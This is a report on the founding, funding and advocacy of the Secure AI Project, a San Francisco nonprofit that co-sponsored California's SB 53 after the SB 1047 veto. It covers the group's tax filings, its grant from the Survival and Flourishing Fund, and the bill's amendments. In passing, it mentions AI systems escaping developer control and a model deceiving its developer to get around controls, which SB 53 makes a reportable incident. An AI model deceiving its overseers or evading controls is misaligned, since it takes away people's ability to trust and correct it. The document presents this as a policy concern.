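# The founding and funding of the Secure AI Project

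## From the SB 1047 veto to a new advocacy group, September 2024 to early 2025

The Secure AI Project is a nonprofit advocacy group in San Francisco that works for laws on "frontier" AI, the most capable general models of the day. Nick Beckstead, a former philanthropic grantmaker, and Thomas Woodside, who came from AI policy research, co-founded it after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later the state enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Secure AI Project co-sponsored. The large-scale harms at issue include chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that escape their developers' control.

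The group had less than $200,000 in its first year. Its funding attracts interest mostly because of a wider argument over who pays for AI safety advocacy. Several of the field's large donors come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Beckstead spent years giving money away within that movement.

### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes from very large AI models. It applied to companies that spent $100 million to train a model or $10 million to modify one, according to Andrews's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. California's attorney general would have received each company's safety plans and could have held the company responsible for any harm, or imminent danger to the public, from a model it directly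 controlled, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Outside auditors would have checked the safety protocols, according to The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*. Before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down fully and promptly, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*, citing the bill's summary. The bill also put obligations on cloud companies that rent out computing power for training and proposed a public computing cluster, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in *SB 1047 (Wiener)*.

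Supporters thought the bill was modest. Legislative staff pointed out in an analysis for a California State Assembly committee that it created no licensing regime and did not ban models above any threshold of computing power. Developers would have to assess risks before using or releasing a powerful model, and the law would forbid use only where the risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage was unreasonable. The staff also assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch.

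Opponents objected to the bill's compliance costs and to the kind of risk it addressed. KQED quoted the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who objected that startups would have to pay lawyers, auditors and consultants to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, replied in the same report that eminent scientists took the risks seriously, and that a person could support the bill without finding a machine uprising plausible.

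Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, and that a law ignoring them could give the public "a false sense of security". In a passage quoted by The Decoder, he also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, yet applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

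These two complaints called for different changes. Covering small models as well would have extended the bill to many more companies, including the startups whose legal costs worried Ng, while regulating by setting and use would have required a different kind of law. Newsom did not reject all regulation. After the veto, he convened a working group of AI experts, and Senator Scott Wiener's office later presented SB 53 as a bill that put the group's recommendations into law.

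### Bill sponsors in California

In the US Congress, the sponsor of a bill is the member who introduces it. California calls that legislator the author and uses "sponsor" for an outside organisation that proposes or backs a bill and works with the author to pass it. A sponsor may supply the idea or a draft, gather supporters, send witnesses to hearings and answer objections, but it cannot vote on the bill. The press release on SB 1047 from Senator Scott Wiener's office lists Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors and three advocacy groups as sponsors.

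Those three were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. KQED described the Action Fund as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security California Action is the state branch of Economic Security Project Action, which lobbies on economic policy. In a joint statement on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three groups called the decision a setback and promised that supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation.

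Two of the SB 1047 sponsors also sponsored the next bill, SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 8 April 2025, lists the sponsors as Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The new group therefore had the role that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had held a year earlier. Beckstead had also come to it from the Center for AI Safety, but these links are not enough to show that one organisation succeeded the other, and no public document describes a formal handover.

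### What 501(c)(4) status allows

Sponsoring bills is lobbying, and US tax law limits how much of it some nonprofits can do. Most charities fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, but the charities can devote only a limited share of their work to lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns. The Secure AI Project is a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation. It can lobby without a fixed limit and do some election work, as long as elections are not its main activity, but its donors generally get no charitable deduction.

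Neither a public charity nor a 501(c)(4) group has to publish its donors' names. A charity must still give the names of its larger donors to the IRS in confidence, but a 501(c)(4) group has not had to do so since 2020. The two also tend to get their money from different sources. Private foundations give heavily to charities and must publish lists of their grants, so an outsider can often trace part of a charity's income through the foundations' filings. A foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying, so a lobbying group depends more on individuals, whose gifts need not appear in any public filing.

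Both kinds of nonprofit must file a yearly public return. ProPublica, a news organisation that runs a large database of these filings, describes Form 990 as an information return that most tax-exempt organisations must file. It gives income, spending, assets and the names of officers. Organisations with receipts under $200,000 and modest assets may file a shorter version, Form 990-EZ.

### The first tax return and the founding date

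The Secure AI Project filed the short form for 2024. Siviq's *Secure AI Project*, an entry in an online index of nonprofit filings, reproduces the figures:

| Item on the 2024 return | Figure |
|---|---|
| Assets on 1 January 2024 | $0 |
| Revenue, all from contributions | $195,025 |
| Spending | $0 |
| Assets on 31 December 2024 | $195,025 |
| Liabilities | $0 |
| Officers | Nicholas Beckstead, CEO, 40 hours a week, unpaid |

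The group had a full-time chief executive but recorded no spending in 2024, which its accounting method partly explains. It kept its books on a cash basis, counting money only when it came in or went out. The $195,025 had therefore arrived by the end of December, and any bill or salary that the group put off until January would not appear. People may have been working for the group in 2024 even though it paid nothing out that year.

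The return includes the schedule for large contributors, which normally means that at least one donor gave $5,000 or more. In the public copy, the word "restricted" replaces each name, address and amount. The filing also includes the public support test that the IRS requires of charities, and it lists the whole $195,025 as public support. A 501(c)(4) group does not have to pass this test, and the entry does not show how many donors gave the money.

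Online directories disagree about when the Secure AI Project was founded. Some give 2022 or 2023, others December 2024. The tax return is strong evidence against the earlier dates, since the group had no assets at the start of 2024 and spent nothing that year, and Siviq holds no earlier filing. Beckstead's career also suggests a later founding, because he was running another organisation until November 2022. His personal page, *About Me* (2025), describes the Secure AI Project as "recently founded" and is dated 18 February 2025.

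The return does not give the group's date of incorporation. It covers a period beginning on 1 January 2024, and a new corporation's first tax year would normally begin on the day it was formed, which would put the group's founding nine months before the veto. But the preparer could just as easily have entered the ordinary calendar year, and an organisation that had existed since January would probably have paid for something by December. Late 2024 is the most likely founding date, and December is plausible. The return identifies the group as a corporation and names Delaware as the state that receives a copy, which may mean that the founders incorporated there, as many American nonprofits do.

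The February page is also the earliest dated public mention of the group found so far, about seven weeks before the hearing on SB 53. Beckstead signed the group's 2024 tax return on 30 October 2025, and the filing lists 14 November as its transmission date. SB 53 was already law by then, so people following the bill through the legislature could not have looked up even the size of its new co-sponsor's budget.

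### The founders

Beckstead trained as a philosopher. According to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, he co-founded the first US chapter of Giving What We Can as a doctoral student at Rutgers University and pledged half of his after-tax income until retirement. The group's members pledge part of their income to effective charities. After a research fellowship at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 as one of its early employees. Open Philanthropy is a large grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, and he managed its grants in several fields, including scientific research and machine learning safety.

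In November 2021 Beckstead became chief executive of the FTX Foundation and ran its Future Fund, which gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He resigned with the rest of the fund's staff in November 2022, when the exchange collapsed. Before the Secure AI Project he also consulted on AI safety and governance and was policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, though *About Me* gives no dates for either. His main posts were thus, in order, Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund and the Center for AI Safety, a history that critics of the Secure AI Project later drew on.

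Woodside had worked at the Center for AI Safety too, and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Between them, the two founders knew the donors, federal policy research, and one of the organisations behind SB 1047.

Accounts of the group usually leave out a third founder, Koji Flynn-Do. According to LawAI's staff page, *Koji Flynn-Do*, Flynn-Do "co-founded Secure AI Project" before becoming chief of staff for US policy at LawAI, a legal research organisation. Flynn-Do studied mathematics and statistics, then advised Longview Philanthropy on nuclear weapons policy and did research for Founders Pledge on how philanthropists should divide their money among causes. Both organisations advise donors, so two of the three founders came to AI legislation from philanthropy. The 2024 return names only Beckstead as an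 officer, which is consistent with LawAI's account because a founder need not be an officer.

### Three aims, and how far they retreat from SB 1047

On the same return, the group said it wanted state and federal legislatures to require large AI developers to publish safety and security protocols, which describe how the developers assess, test for and reduce severe risks. It also wanted legislatures to protect whistleblowers from retaliation when they reveal unsafe practices or breaches of the rules, and to give developers "clear incentives to mitigate risk" in line with the industry's best practices.

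The first aim is deliberately modest. The major developers had already agreed voluntarily to publish such protocols, as the group noted, so a legal duty would mainly stop them from backing out and bind any large rival that had never signed up. SB 1047 would also have required safety plans, but it added much heavier duties that the three aims omit, including a shutdown capability, compulsory outside audits, obligations on cloud companies, and a ban on using a model whose risks are unreasonable. SB 1047 would have let the state act against conduct it judged dangerous, whereas under a publication rule the developer writes its own protocol and outsiders can read it and complain. How much this improves safety depends on whether anyone can hold the developer to what it wrote.

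SB 1047 had also contained whistleblower protection, so its inclusion was not a retreat. It also makes a rule requiring companies to publish their protocols more useful, because outsiders can read a protocol but usually only employees can tell whether the company follows it.

The aim about incentives is less clear. It could mean a mild measure, such as legal protection for companies that follow good practice, or liability for those that do not, which would bring back one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. The reference to industry's own best practices suggests the milder reading, because it would let developers collectively set much of the standard that a court or regulator would apply to them.

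These aims do not address Newsom's first complaint, because they still concern large developers and would leave out small specialised models, as SB 1047 would have. They better address the complaint that the bill was too strict, since publishing a document is far easier for a company than proving a model safe enough to release.

Beckstead signed the return after SB 53 had become law, so its wording may partly reflect hindsight. The undated entry *Secure AI Project* on the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours describes a narrower programme of state legislation to make the largest developers more open about how they guard against severe risks. It doesn't mention whistleblowers or incentives. The March 2025 version of SB 53 had a different emphasis again. It included whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster but did not yet require the publication of safety protocols.

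## Who paid for the first year

According to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, the Secure AI Project's stated policy is to rely on individuals and on nonprofit institutions that share its mission, and to refuse money from companies and foreign governments. The project does not name any donors in this policy, and as a 501(c)(4) group it has no duty to do so.

The ban on corporate money matters because the group wants AI companies to be regulated, and a developer that paid for its campaign could try to steer the rules towards its own practices or against a rival. But the founders, employees and shareholders of those companies can still give their own money. "Nonprofit institutions" is also a broad category that could include a large foundation or a fund that passes on one person's wealth.

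The only donor on record is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in the AI developer Anthropic. He supported the Secure AI Project in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The evidence for this comes from the funders.

### Jaan Tallinn's grant

SFF organises grant recommendations, mainly for Tallinn, who has funded it since 2019. Most of the money goes to reducing the risk that AI causes a global catastrophe. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists liability laws, speed limits on AI, certification of data centres and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities. These go well beyond the publication rule and whistleblower protection the Secure AI Project was seeking, although its third aim, "clear incentives" for developers, could include liability.

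The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Secure AI Project, Inc. as a recipient of "general support", which lets the group decide how to spend the money. Tallinn made part of some other recipients' funding conditional on their raising matching sums elsewhere, but the Secure AI Project's grant had no such condition. SFF did not mark the recommendation as one that an evaluator wished to disown publicly, as it does when that happens.

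The grant was a small part of SFF's funding round. SFF recommended $34.33 million in total, including about $29 million for AI work, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

The group's entry lists a recommendation of $383,000 and an earlier "Speculation Grant" of $520,000. Because of how SFF sets its amounts, the size of the grant is neither $383,000 nor the sum of the two figures.

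### How the S-Process sets an amount

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, took part in 2025. For each application, an evaluator enters a marginal utility function, an estimate of how much good each additional dollar would do. The estimate usually falls as the grant grows. An evaluator might think that a new group's first $200,000 would do a lot of good because it pays for the first staff, and that the next $200,000 would do half as much. The evaluator stops supporting more money for that group once another applicant could make better use of the next dollar.

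The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their estimates as the round goes on. Tallinn enters functions that describe how much he values letting each evaluator direct another dollar. The software combines these with the evaluators' estimates and simulates many ways of dividing the money. In 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

He therefore had a say at the start and end of the process, though other people did most of the judging. Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Tallinn created SFF largely to avoid making donation decisions himself, so that people he met would have less reason to treat him as a fundraising target. The grant is good evidence that Tallinn paid for the group's work, but weaker evidence that he chose the group himself.

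Six evaluators worked in the Main Track, three in the Fairness Track and three in the Freedom Track. Applicants could flag their work for either of the specialised tracks, but evaluators in all three could consider any group with an approved Speculation Grant. SFF says evaluators crossed these boundaries so often that the labels lost much of their meaning, so money from the Freedom Track was not necessarily for work on freedom.

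SFF then added a simulated thirteenth evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages the other twelve evaluators' functions equally. An applicant's total recommendation is the sum of the amounts from the three tracks and from this simulated evaluator.

The recommendation for the Secure AI Project totalled $383,000, with $331,000 from the Freedom Track, $33,000 from the Main Track and $19,000 from the Fairness Track. About 86 per cent came from the three people in the Freedom Track. Nothing came from the synthetic mean, which fits the pattern of strong support from part of the panel, because averaging can put a group that a few people rate highly behind one that most people rate fairly well. SFF designed the S-Process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and it warns that the results do not represent the evaluators' average opinion.

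### Why the total is $520,000

A Speculation Grant is an advance. The S-Process takes months, and some applicants need money sooner, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets people called Speculators approve grants before the round ends. A Speculator can act as soon as a week after a request, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. Tallinn pays for these grants too.

The advance counts toward whatever total the round later recommends. If that total is more than the group has already received, SFF recommends paying the difference. Otherwise, the group keeps the full advance and receives nothing further.

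Encode, another sponsor of SB 53, took part in the same round and shows how the rule works in the more usual case:

| | Secure AI Project | Encode |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $33,000 | $12,000 |
| Freedom Track | $331,000 | $504,000 |
| Fairness Track | $19,000 | $0 |
| Synthetic mean | $0 | $0 |
| Total recommendation | $383,000 | $516,000 |
| Speculation Grant | $520,000 | $234,000 |
| Further payment after the round | $0 | $282,000 |
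| Intended total | $520,000 | $516,000 |

Encode's advance was smaller than its recommendation, so SFF intended to top it up by $282,000. The Secure AI Project's advance of $520,000 was $137,000 larger than its recommendation of $383,000, so SFF had nothing to add, and the intended total is $520,000. Quoting only the recommendation understates the grant, and adding the two figures to get $903,000 counts $383,000 twice.

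The two groups were due almost the same amount, despite their very different recommendations. SFF's published table does not list the third sponsor of SB 53, Economic Security California Action. It does list a $772,000 recommendation for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047.

SFF describes these sums as intended grants and warns that some might fall through, but its totals for the round imply that at most about a tenth of the Secure AI Project's $520,000 could still have been outstanding when SFF published the results. Seven organisations in the table had Speculation Grants larger than their recommendations, by a total of about $590,000. SFF reports the same sum as money "already distributed" in excess of its recommendations, and the differences reach that total only if the Secure AI Project's $137,000 is included. Across the whole round, SFF lists only about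 $50,000 in Speculation Grants that recipients were still waiting for and that did not depend on matching.

The advance was the largest in the published table, ahead of $490,000 for a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Most Speculators could not have approved that much alone. In February 2025 SFF had about 40 Speculators, and it reported a typical individual budget of $400,000 and an average of about $500,000. Several Speculators probably contributed to the group's grant, although one with an unusually large budget could have made it. SFF does not identify the Speculators involved.

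Speculators have a reason to choose carefully, because their future budgets grow or shrink depending on how the round's evaluators rate their grants. In SFF's example, Alice spends $50,000 of her $200,000 budget on one organisation. The evaluators later judge that this grant did as much good as $33,000 spent on the round's best opportunity. If Tallinn replenishes budgets at three times the assessed value, Alice gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 to spend next time.

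The replenishment depends on how much good the evaluators think the advanced money did, so by this measure an advance can exceed the recommendation without being a mistake. The evaluators may have valued most of the $520,000 highly. The lower recommendation means only that the S-Process would have stopped at $383,000 with the money available in the round.

### Suggestions to other donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates that the Secure AI Project would have received another $110,000 if the round's budget had been $5 million larger, and another $220,000 if it had been $15 million larger. The $220,000 includes the $110,000.

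For the first $5 million, SFF used the functions Tallinn had already set for each evaluator. Those functions did not cover larger amounts, so SFF divided the remaining $10 million among the evaluators in proportion to his earlier preferences. The $220,000 therefore involved more extrapolation than the $110,000.

SFF published the list to guide other donors' giving on top of Tallinn's, which implies that those donations should add to the $520,000. But the simulation uses the same estimates that produced $383,000. If it started from that figure, an extra $110,000 would have brought the group to only $493,000, less than it already had. SFF does not explain how it treated groups with oversized advances. Either way, the figures are suggestions and do not show that any other donor gave.

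### Zvi Mowshowitz's endorsement

Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the three Freedom Track evaluators, later recommended the group to the public. He writes a newsletter, largely about AI, and has evaluated applications for SFF three times. The other two evaluators were Nell Watson and a person who chose to remain anonymous.

In a November 2025 guide for donors, Mowshowitz called the Secure AI Project "the real deal" and praised its attention to detail and its results. He gave it his highest confidence rating and put its funding need in the top category, for organisations that could probably make good use of more than about $2 million. That threshold is roughly four times Tallinn's grant, but it is one adviser's estimate of what the group could use and is little evidence of what it had raised or planned to spend.

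Mowshowitz also disclosed that he had had "the opportunity to consult and collaborate with them". He did not specify in the entry when this happened, what it involved or whether anyone paid him. He had seen the group's work at first hand, which he could not have done with most of the organisations on his list, but he was also praising people he had worked with. He warned donors that he had lacked the time to seriously investigate all the promising SFF applications and had relied heavily on rules of thumb.

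SFF publishes only the total for each track, so the Freedom Track's $331,000 can't be credited to Mowshowitz. Any of the three evaluators could have accounted for most of it. Mowshowitz is also one of the Speculators SFF names, but nothing connects him to the group's Speculation Grant. When a Speculator is also an evaluator, SFF removes that person's estimates before deciding how much to replenish their budget. This stops Speculators from rewarding their own choices, but they can still support the same group in the main round.

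Mowshowitz's entry on the Secure AI Project concerns its advocacy for public safety and security protocols. He was describing the Effective Institutions Project when he wrote elsewhere in the guide of "big wins" that included better safety practices at a major AI lab.

### The search for other donors

Tallinn's grant may overlap with the $195,025 that the group reported for 2024. SFF accepts applications all year and counts a Speculation Grant made between rounds towards the next one, so a grant made in December 2024 could appear both on the group's 2024 tax return and in SFF's 2025 table. SFF does not date its Speculation Grants, and the public copy of the return does not show the donors' names. If the two sums are separate, the known income from the group's founding to the end of the 2025 round is about $715,000. If all of the 2024 money came from the Speculation Grant, the total is $520,000,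 and there is no evidence of any donor besides Tallinn.

The group's tax return for 2025 should narrow this range. In June 2026 Siviq still had only the 2024 return. The 2025 return was due in May 2026 but was not necessarily late, because nonprofits can get an extension to November and the group filed its previous return in that month. If most of the $520,000 arrived in 2025, the group's income was too high for the short form, and it would have to file the full Form 990. That form would show its total contributions for the year, so a reader could estimate how much came from people other than Tallinn, but it would not name them.

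A second grant from Tallinn through the S-Process would normally appear among the recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's next round. The fund set an application deadline of 22 April 2026, budgeted $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track, and expected to announce the main round's recommendations in September.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, is a possible funder because Koji Flynn-Do, the Secure AI Project's third founder, once did research for it. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund made five grants on frontier AI in the first half of 2026, totalling over $1 million, but none went to the Secure AI Project. The recipients were FAR.AI, Apart Research, the EvalEval Coalition, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Future Matters. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains that the fund was trying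 to help regulators test AI models and help organisations in the field coordinate. Lobbying in American state legislatures was outside that focus, so the lack of a grant is unsurprising. The list covers only one fund, in a period after the group's first year, and would not include gifts that Founders Pledge members made on their own.

Open Philanthropy, where Beckstead once worked, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It publishes a database of its grants, but it also advises other donors, whose direct gifts may not appear there. A search of the database could confirm a grant but could not rule out gifts made on the funder's advice. Such gifts suit a lobbying group, which depends heavily on individual donors, but there is no evidence that the Secure AI Project received any.

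## Co-sponsoring SB 53, January to September 2025

According to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, just over three months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It became law on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. The bill initially covered whistleblowers and public computing. Amendments in July expanded it to include transparency duties for AI developers, and later amendments narrowed it before the final votes.

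The Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 with Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had both worked on SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The April, July and September committee analyses do not list the fund among SB 53's supporters.

Some people worked on both SB 1047 and SB 53. The lobbyist Lea-Ann Tratten testified twice on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, then testified for the Secure AI Project on 1 July 2025, according to her entry in the hearings database of the news organisation CalMatters. Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 as a lawyer for one of its sponsors, was now Encode's general counsel.

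### Whistleblowers and a public computing cluster

The spring version of SB 53 had two parts. One set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and startups. To show why academics might need it, the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a newspaper report that Meta wanted 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68.

The other part protected employees of developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. A company could not punish an employee for telling the authorities about a "critical risk", meaning a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

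In a joint letter, the three sponsors explained why existing law did not adequately protect AI company employees who reported dangers. In an established industry, a dangerous practice usually breaks some rule, so the law protects an employee who reports it. Few rules applied to AI companies, so an employee could report a grave danger and have no protection because the company had done nothing illegal. Broad confidentiality agreements made reporting even riskier. The sponsors added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting channels, so the bill's provision on such channels would only write an emerging norm into law.

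The committee received no opposition in time for its April hearing. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to a California Legislature floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

### The expert report and the July amendments

The working group that Newsom had convened after the veto published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which developers would disclose how they manage risks, report serious incidents and face outside evaluation. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, from MultiState, said the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener.

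Wiener announced his amendments on 9 July. They would require large developers to publish their safety and security protocols, release a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state attorney general.

In a press release that day from Encode AI (2025), Thomas Woodside argued that the experts had found a growing consensus for openness about safety practices, and that SB 53 would provide "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure". Among the other sponsors, Calvin said the bill would make companies' voluntary commitments binding, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spent much of her statement on CalCompute, which she called a public option for cloud computing.

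The Secure AI Project made a fuller case in a letter with a coalition of technology equity groups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, reproduced the letter. It matched four of the experts' recommendations to provisions of the bill: published protocols, published risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It also cited the passage behind the clause requiring developers to explain why they had decided to release a model. The letter argued that the burden would be small, since the bill covered only the largest developers and asked for less than they already did voluntarily.

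The committee's staff wanted stricter requirements. They compared a developer assessing itself to a student grading their own exam, and pointed out that New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that had passed that state's legislature, required independent audits. Wiener agreed to yearly outside audits from 2030. He also agreed that developers should publish the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, disclose whether they could shut it down, and report imminent threats within 24 hours. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. Another change loosened the bill by exempting companies with yearly revenue of $100 million or less. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0.

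### Supporters and opponents

The list of supporters grew from 16 entries in April to 40 in July and 56 in September, although Encode appears under three names on the July and September lists. AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI were on it from the start. By September it also included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, the University of California and several parents' groups. Anthropic was the only developer of frontier models on the list.

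Most of the opposition came from trade associations. On the September list, the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association, a software industry association and a Los Angeles business federation opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. OpenAI, Google and Meta appear on neither side, though a company can let its trade association argue on its behalf. Staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

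The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, and that a developer's size was a poor guide to it. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with a small organisation. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on the developer, although the sponsors claimed that SB 53 put its report into practice. But covering small developers would have revived the industry's own complaint about costs to startups.

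The same coalition worried that detailed disclosures would help attackers, and likened publishing a developer's cybersecurity practices to a bank posting a map of its cameras. It also wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before paying a fine, and to have clearer limits on their responsibility for models that others had modified.

The Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and the planning requirements impractical. It also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which Wiener's July amendments had already replaced with a measure of computing power.

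### What the sponsors lost by September

Committee staff listed the changes made "to address opposition concerns" in a second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for a hearing on 11 September. The main ones were these:

| Provision | July, with the committee's amendments | September |
|---|---|---|
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
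| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on a state department's advice |

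The September text cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but this affected only companies that knowingly created a serious danger for at least the second time. The July text had already capped the penalty for a first such violation at $1 million. For an unknowing and harmless mistake, such as a late report, it had set a maximum of $10,000 and given first offenders 30 days to correct the problem. The September text replaced these tiers with a single $1 million ceiling and made the amount depend on severity, which raised the theoretical maximum for a minor error a hundredfold. The trade associations complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

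The new revenue threshold freed companies earning between $100 million and $500 million from the heavier duties. But companies earning less than $100 million, which the July version had exempted altogether, now had some duties if they trained a frontier model. They would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical incidents. The civil penalty, however, applied only to large developers.

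The other concessions were more clearly losses for the sponsors. Companies often hire outsiders to test models for dangerous behaviour, and these testers lost the bill's protection when it stopped covering contractors. Keeping internal assessments confidential was a loss because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The state would receive a summary, but independent researchers could not check it.

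The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) indicate that legislators removed the audits in one round of amendments and made the internal assessments confidential in a later one.

### Anthropic's endorsement and the final votes

Anthropic was not on the July list of supporters. Its later letter mentions the confidential summaries of internal assessments, so it was endorsing the narrower bill. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and several rivals already did.

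The letter also argued that existing practice should be put into law because competition could otherwise tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. By the same reasoning, a company that already meets the requirements has a motive to want its competitors bound by them, as critics later emphasised.

The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September. An early count was 45 to 7, and FastDemocracy lists 59 members in favour. The Senate approved the amended version by 29 votes to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Nobody in the Senate had voted against the May version, which covered whistleblowers and computing, so the transparency duties probably lost it some support. In *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the Center for AI Safety called the bill a "weaker sequel" but thought Newsom was more likely to sign it than its predecessor, because it only required transparency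 and drew on his own experts' recommendations.

### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must meet all of the law's requirements.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, previously called a safety and security protocol. The framework describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its unreleased models from theft. The company must review it every year and explain any significant change within 30 days. It may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

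The law requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. Because the law does not set a standard for the framework, a company that commits to little in it can comply easily. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation equals 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Senator Scott Wiener's office called this requirement a world first. Developers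 also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt.

The law therefore includes two of the Secure AI Project's three stated aims, published protocols and whistleblower protection. It includes the third, "clear incentives" to reduce risk, only in a weak form. Companies face publicity and modest fines, but Wiener's office emphasised that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. CalCompute also survived, but only as a plan that cannot begin until the state funds it.

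### Lobbying money

An organisation that hires a lobbyist in California normally has to report its payments to the state. No such report from the Secure AI Project for 2025 has been found, so how much it spent on SB 53 is unknown. Tratten's testimony shows that the project had a professional lobbyist, but CalMatters' database does not record fees.

Route Fifty (2026) reported that Google spent more than $3.5 million in 2025 on California lobbying related to technology funding and generative AI. Anthropic spent more than $200,000 and OpenAI more than $155,000. The Secure AI Project's known income from its founding to the end of the 2025 grant round was at most about $715,000, roughly a fifth of Google's figure, and it had to pay for all the group's work, not just lobbying.

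These figures cover a year's lobbying on many subjects. They also include Google, which was not a registered opponent of SB 53, and Anthropic, which supported it, so they do not measure the campaign against the bill. The trade associations' spending against it would be a better comparison, but the published totals do not list that spending separately. CalMatters (2026) put technology companies' total spending on California politics in 2025 at $39 million. Meta accounted for nearly $30 million of it, including $20 million for a political committee backing candidates who favour AI deregulation, according to Pasadena Now.

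### How much influence the group had

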